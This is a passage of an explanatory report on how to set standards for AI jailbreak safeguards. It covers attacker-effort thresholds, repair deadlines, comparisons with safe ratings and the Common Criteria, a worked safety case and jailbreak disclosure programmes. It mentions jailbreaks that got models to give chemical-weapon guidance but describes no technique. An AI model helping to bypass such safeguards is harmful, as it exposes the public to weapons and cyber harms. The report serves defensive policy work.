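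Requiring that a bypass take a minimum amount of expert effort fits what safeguards can realistically do, which is make attacks slow and expensive. FAR.AI estimates this effort in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in its weakest area at $24, so the model would have failed even a modest minimum. The main objection to this standard is that only the first attacker has to make the effort. Results also go out of date as attack tools improve.

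Another standard would allow a release if bypasses added no risk beyond that of models already available. This avoids blocking honest users where the block protects nobody, but it lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. After Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, for example, other companies could have argued for dropping much of their protection against exploit-building. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards instead sets a shared minimum based on defences that other developers have adopted. Under it, a careful company can raise expectations for its competitors, though the minimum can't require more than the industry has already thought of.

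The last candidate is a deadline for detecting and repairing bypasses. It allows for safeguard failures and rewards developers who look for them, and outsiders can check the dates. Anthropic blocked Amazon's technique 18 days after the shutdown, so a deadline of a few weeks would have been achievable in that case. However, a repair may cover only the reported technique, as UK AISI expected with GPT-5.6, and it can't take back an answer someone has already received. This standard therefore suits harms that build up through repeated use better than harms that a single answer could cause.

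### What safes and smart cards can teach

Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, rates burglary-resistant safes by how long they withstand attack, not by whether they are unbreakable. A TL-30 safe has withstood 30 minutes of attack by skilled testers with common hand and power tools. The testers can study the design first, and the clock runs only while they are working on the safe. Thirty minutes is enough if an alarm brings the police in 15. UK AISI's expert hours could be interpreted similarly if developers also showed how quickly their monitoring detects an attack and closes the attacker's account.

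The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smart cards, breaks effort down further. Evaluators assign points to an attack for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. In the standard's general scoring table, a day or less adds nothing, needing an expert adds six points, and needing restricted information adds three. An expert who broke a safeguard in six hours with some restricted information and ordinary equipment would score nine. A product that falls to an attack worth fewer than ten points gets no resistance rating. If the same attack took a month, it would score 13, and the product could earn the lowest rating.

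For smart cards, evaluators score finding an attack separately from repeating it, and AI testers could do the same.

The comparison with safes fails mainly because jailbreaks are easy to repeat. A burglar who opens one safe has to start again on the next, while a person who finds a jailbreak can use it immediately on every copy of the model. The burglar also has to work inside someone else's building and may make a lot of noise. A jailbreaker can practise at home with several accounts, so there may be nothing like a burglar alarm to detect the attempts.

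Ratings for physical safes also last longer, because drills and torches improve slowly. A Common Criteria certificate covers a particular version of a product, but AI developers may change their safeguards several times before a launch and again afterwards. A stricter classifier can also block the people it is meant to serve, while a stronger safe still opens for its owner.

### Safety cases

A safety case can combine several of these standards. Engineers have long used such cases for nuclear plants and railways. The developer states a claim about risk, divides it into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and lists the assumptions the argument depends on. In 2025, Anthropic published something close to a safety case for its ASL-3 safeguards, the stronger protections its own policy requires for some models. In the report, Anthropic describes the threats, safeguards and test results, argues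 that the safeguards are sufficient, and says it will keep checking whether the argument still holds.

Suppose a developer claims that bypasses of its cyber safeguards will cause no more than ten additional serious attacks a year. Its argument might use these invented figures:

| Step | Figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Effort to break | Experts need 40 hours per bypass, and criminals spend 400 comparable hours a year looking | 10 bypasses a year |
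| Users helped | Three new people a day use each bypass until it stops working | 3 per day |
| Days to repair | The developer takes 14 days to detect and block each one | 42 people per bypass, 420 a year |
| Harm | One in 20 carries out a serious attack that would otherwise have been too difficult | 21 attacks a year |

The claim fails because 21 attacks is more than ten. The developer could reduce the figure to nine by repairing bypasses in six days, or to about nine by strengthening the safeguard so that each bypass takes 90 hours to find. A rule based only on effort would leave out the option of faster repair.

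How a bypass spreads can change which option is better. If the number of users starts at one and doubles every three days, it reaches four after six days and about 25 after 14. Repair in six days instead of 14 then cuts the number of people helped by a factor of about six, compared with just over two when the bypass spreads steadily.

Every figure in the table is open to dispute. The 400 hours is a guess about criminals, and if the true number is 4,000, the estimate becomes 210 attacks. The 14 days covers only bypasses the developer detects, and a careful attacker might keep one secret for months. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), by researchers at SaferAI and other institutions, applies a quantitative risk model to AI-assisted cyberattacks, but no model can remove the need for such estimates. A reviewer can still use a safety case to see which estimates matter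 most and what evidence would change the result.

Averages are also misleading for rare disasters. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people averages 1,000 deaths a year, but in almost every year nobody dies and the safeguard appears to work. For such harms, a developer would need to argue separately that even one successful bypass is very unlikely to lead to an attack.

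The strongest objection to a safety case is that the company writing it wants to release the model, and can choose favourable assumptions and present them persuasively. The EU's code already calls for companies to justify their releases in a similar way, using criteria they write themselves. A safety case would be a much stronger check if an independent reviewer could demand more tests and reject the argument.

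### How researchers report a bypass

A developer can't score or repair a jailbreak it doesn't know about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded them from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Those buttons let users complain about an answer but not explain the method used to get it.

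In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced detailed guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits may contribute to this kind of silence, since a written record of a risk could later help someone prove negligence. They may be right, but outsiders can't tell whether a company is avoiding lawsuits or its safety team is overworked.

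Researchers also face legal risk, because looking for harmful answers breaks most developers' usage rules. The bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks give accepted participants permission, but require them to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* and judges submissions at its "sole criteria and discretion". Participants need Anthropic's consent to discuss jailbreaks outside the programme, even repaired ones. It is unclear whether they may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

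Some secrecy is sensible, but nondisclosure agreements can distort severity scores. On the CJS scale, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential may get zero for discoverability. A developer could therefore lower a jailbreak's score by having its finder sign an agreement, even though others could still find the same technique.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open, though it is unpaid. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, publish it once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the openness to the pressure on Anthropic after the June shutdown, and want the company to do the same for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons.

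Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that nondisclosure agreements cover only full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed waiting period, and could always inform governments and other affected developers. Companies already have a private channel for some of this information. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement for member firms to share information about jailbreaks and other weaknesses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use it.

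In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, notify every affected company and publish repair times. It could also test each technique on several models, which is necessary for measuring capability gain. The CERT Coordination Center at the Software Engineering Institute has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the centre's existing process, though developers can still choose not to take part.

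Software researchers traditionally waited a few months before publishing a flaw, to give the vendor time to fix it. A company that hosts its own model can often update it for everyone at once, so the wait before publishing a jailbreak could be shorter. A waiting period works badly for open-weight models, because downloaded copies stay vulnerable and publishing the jailbreak is just as dangerous after the wait.
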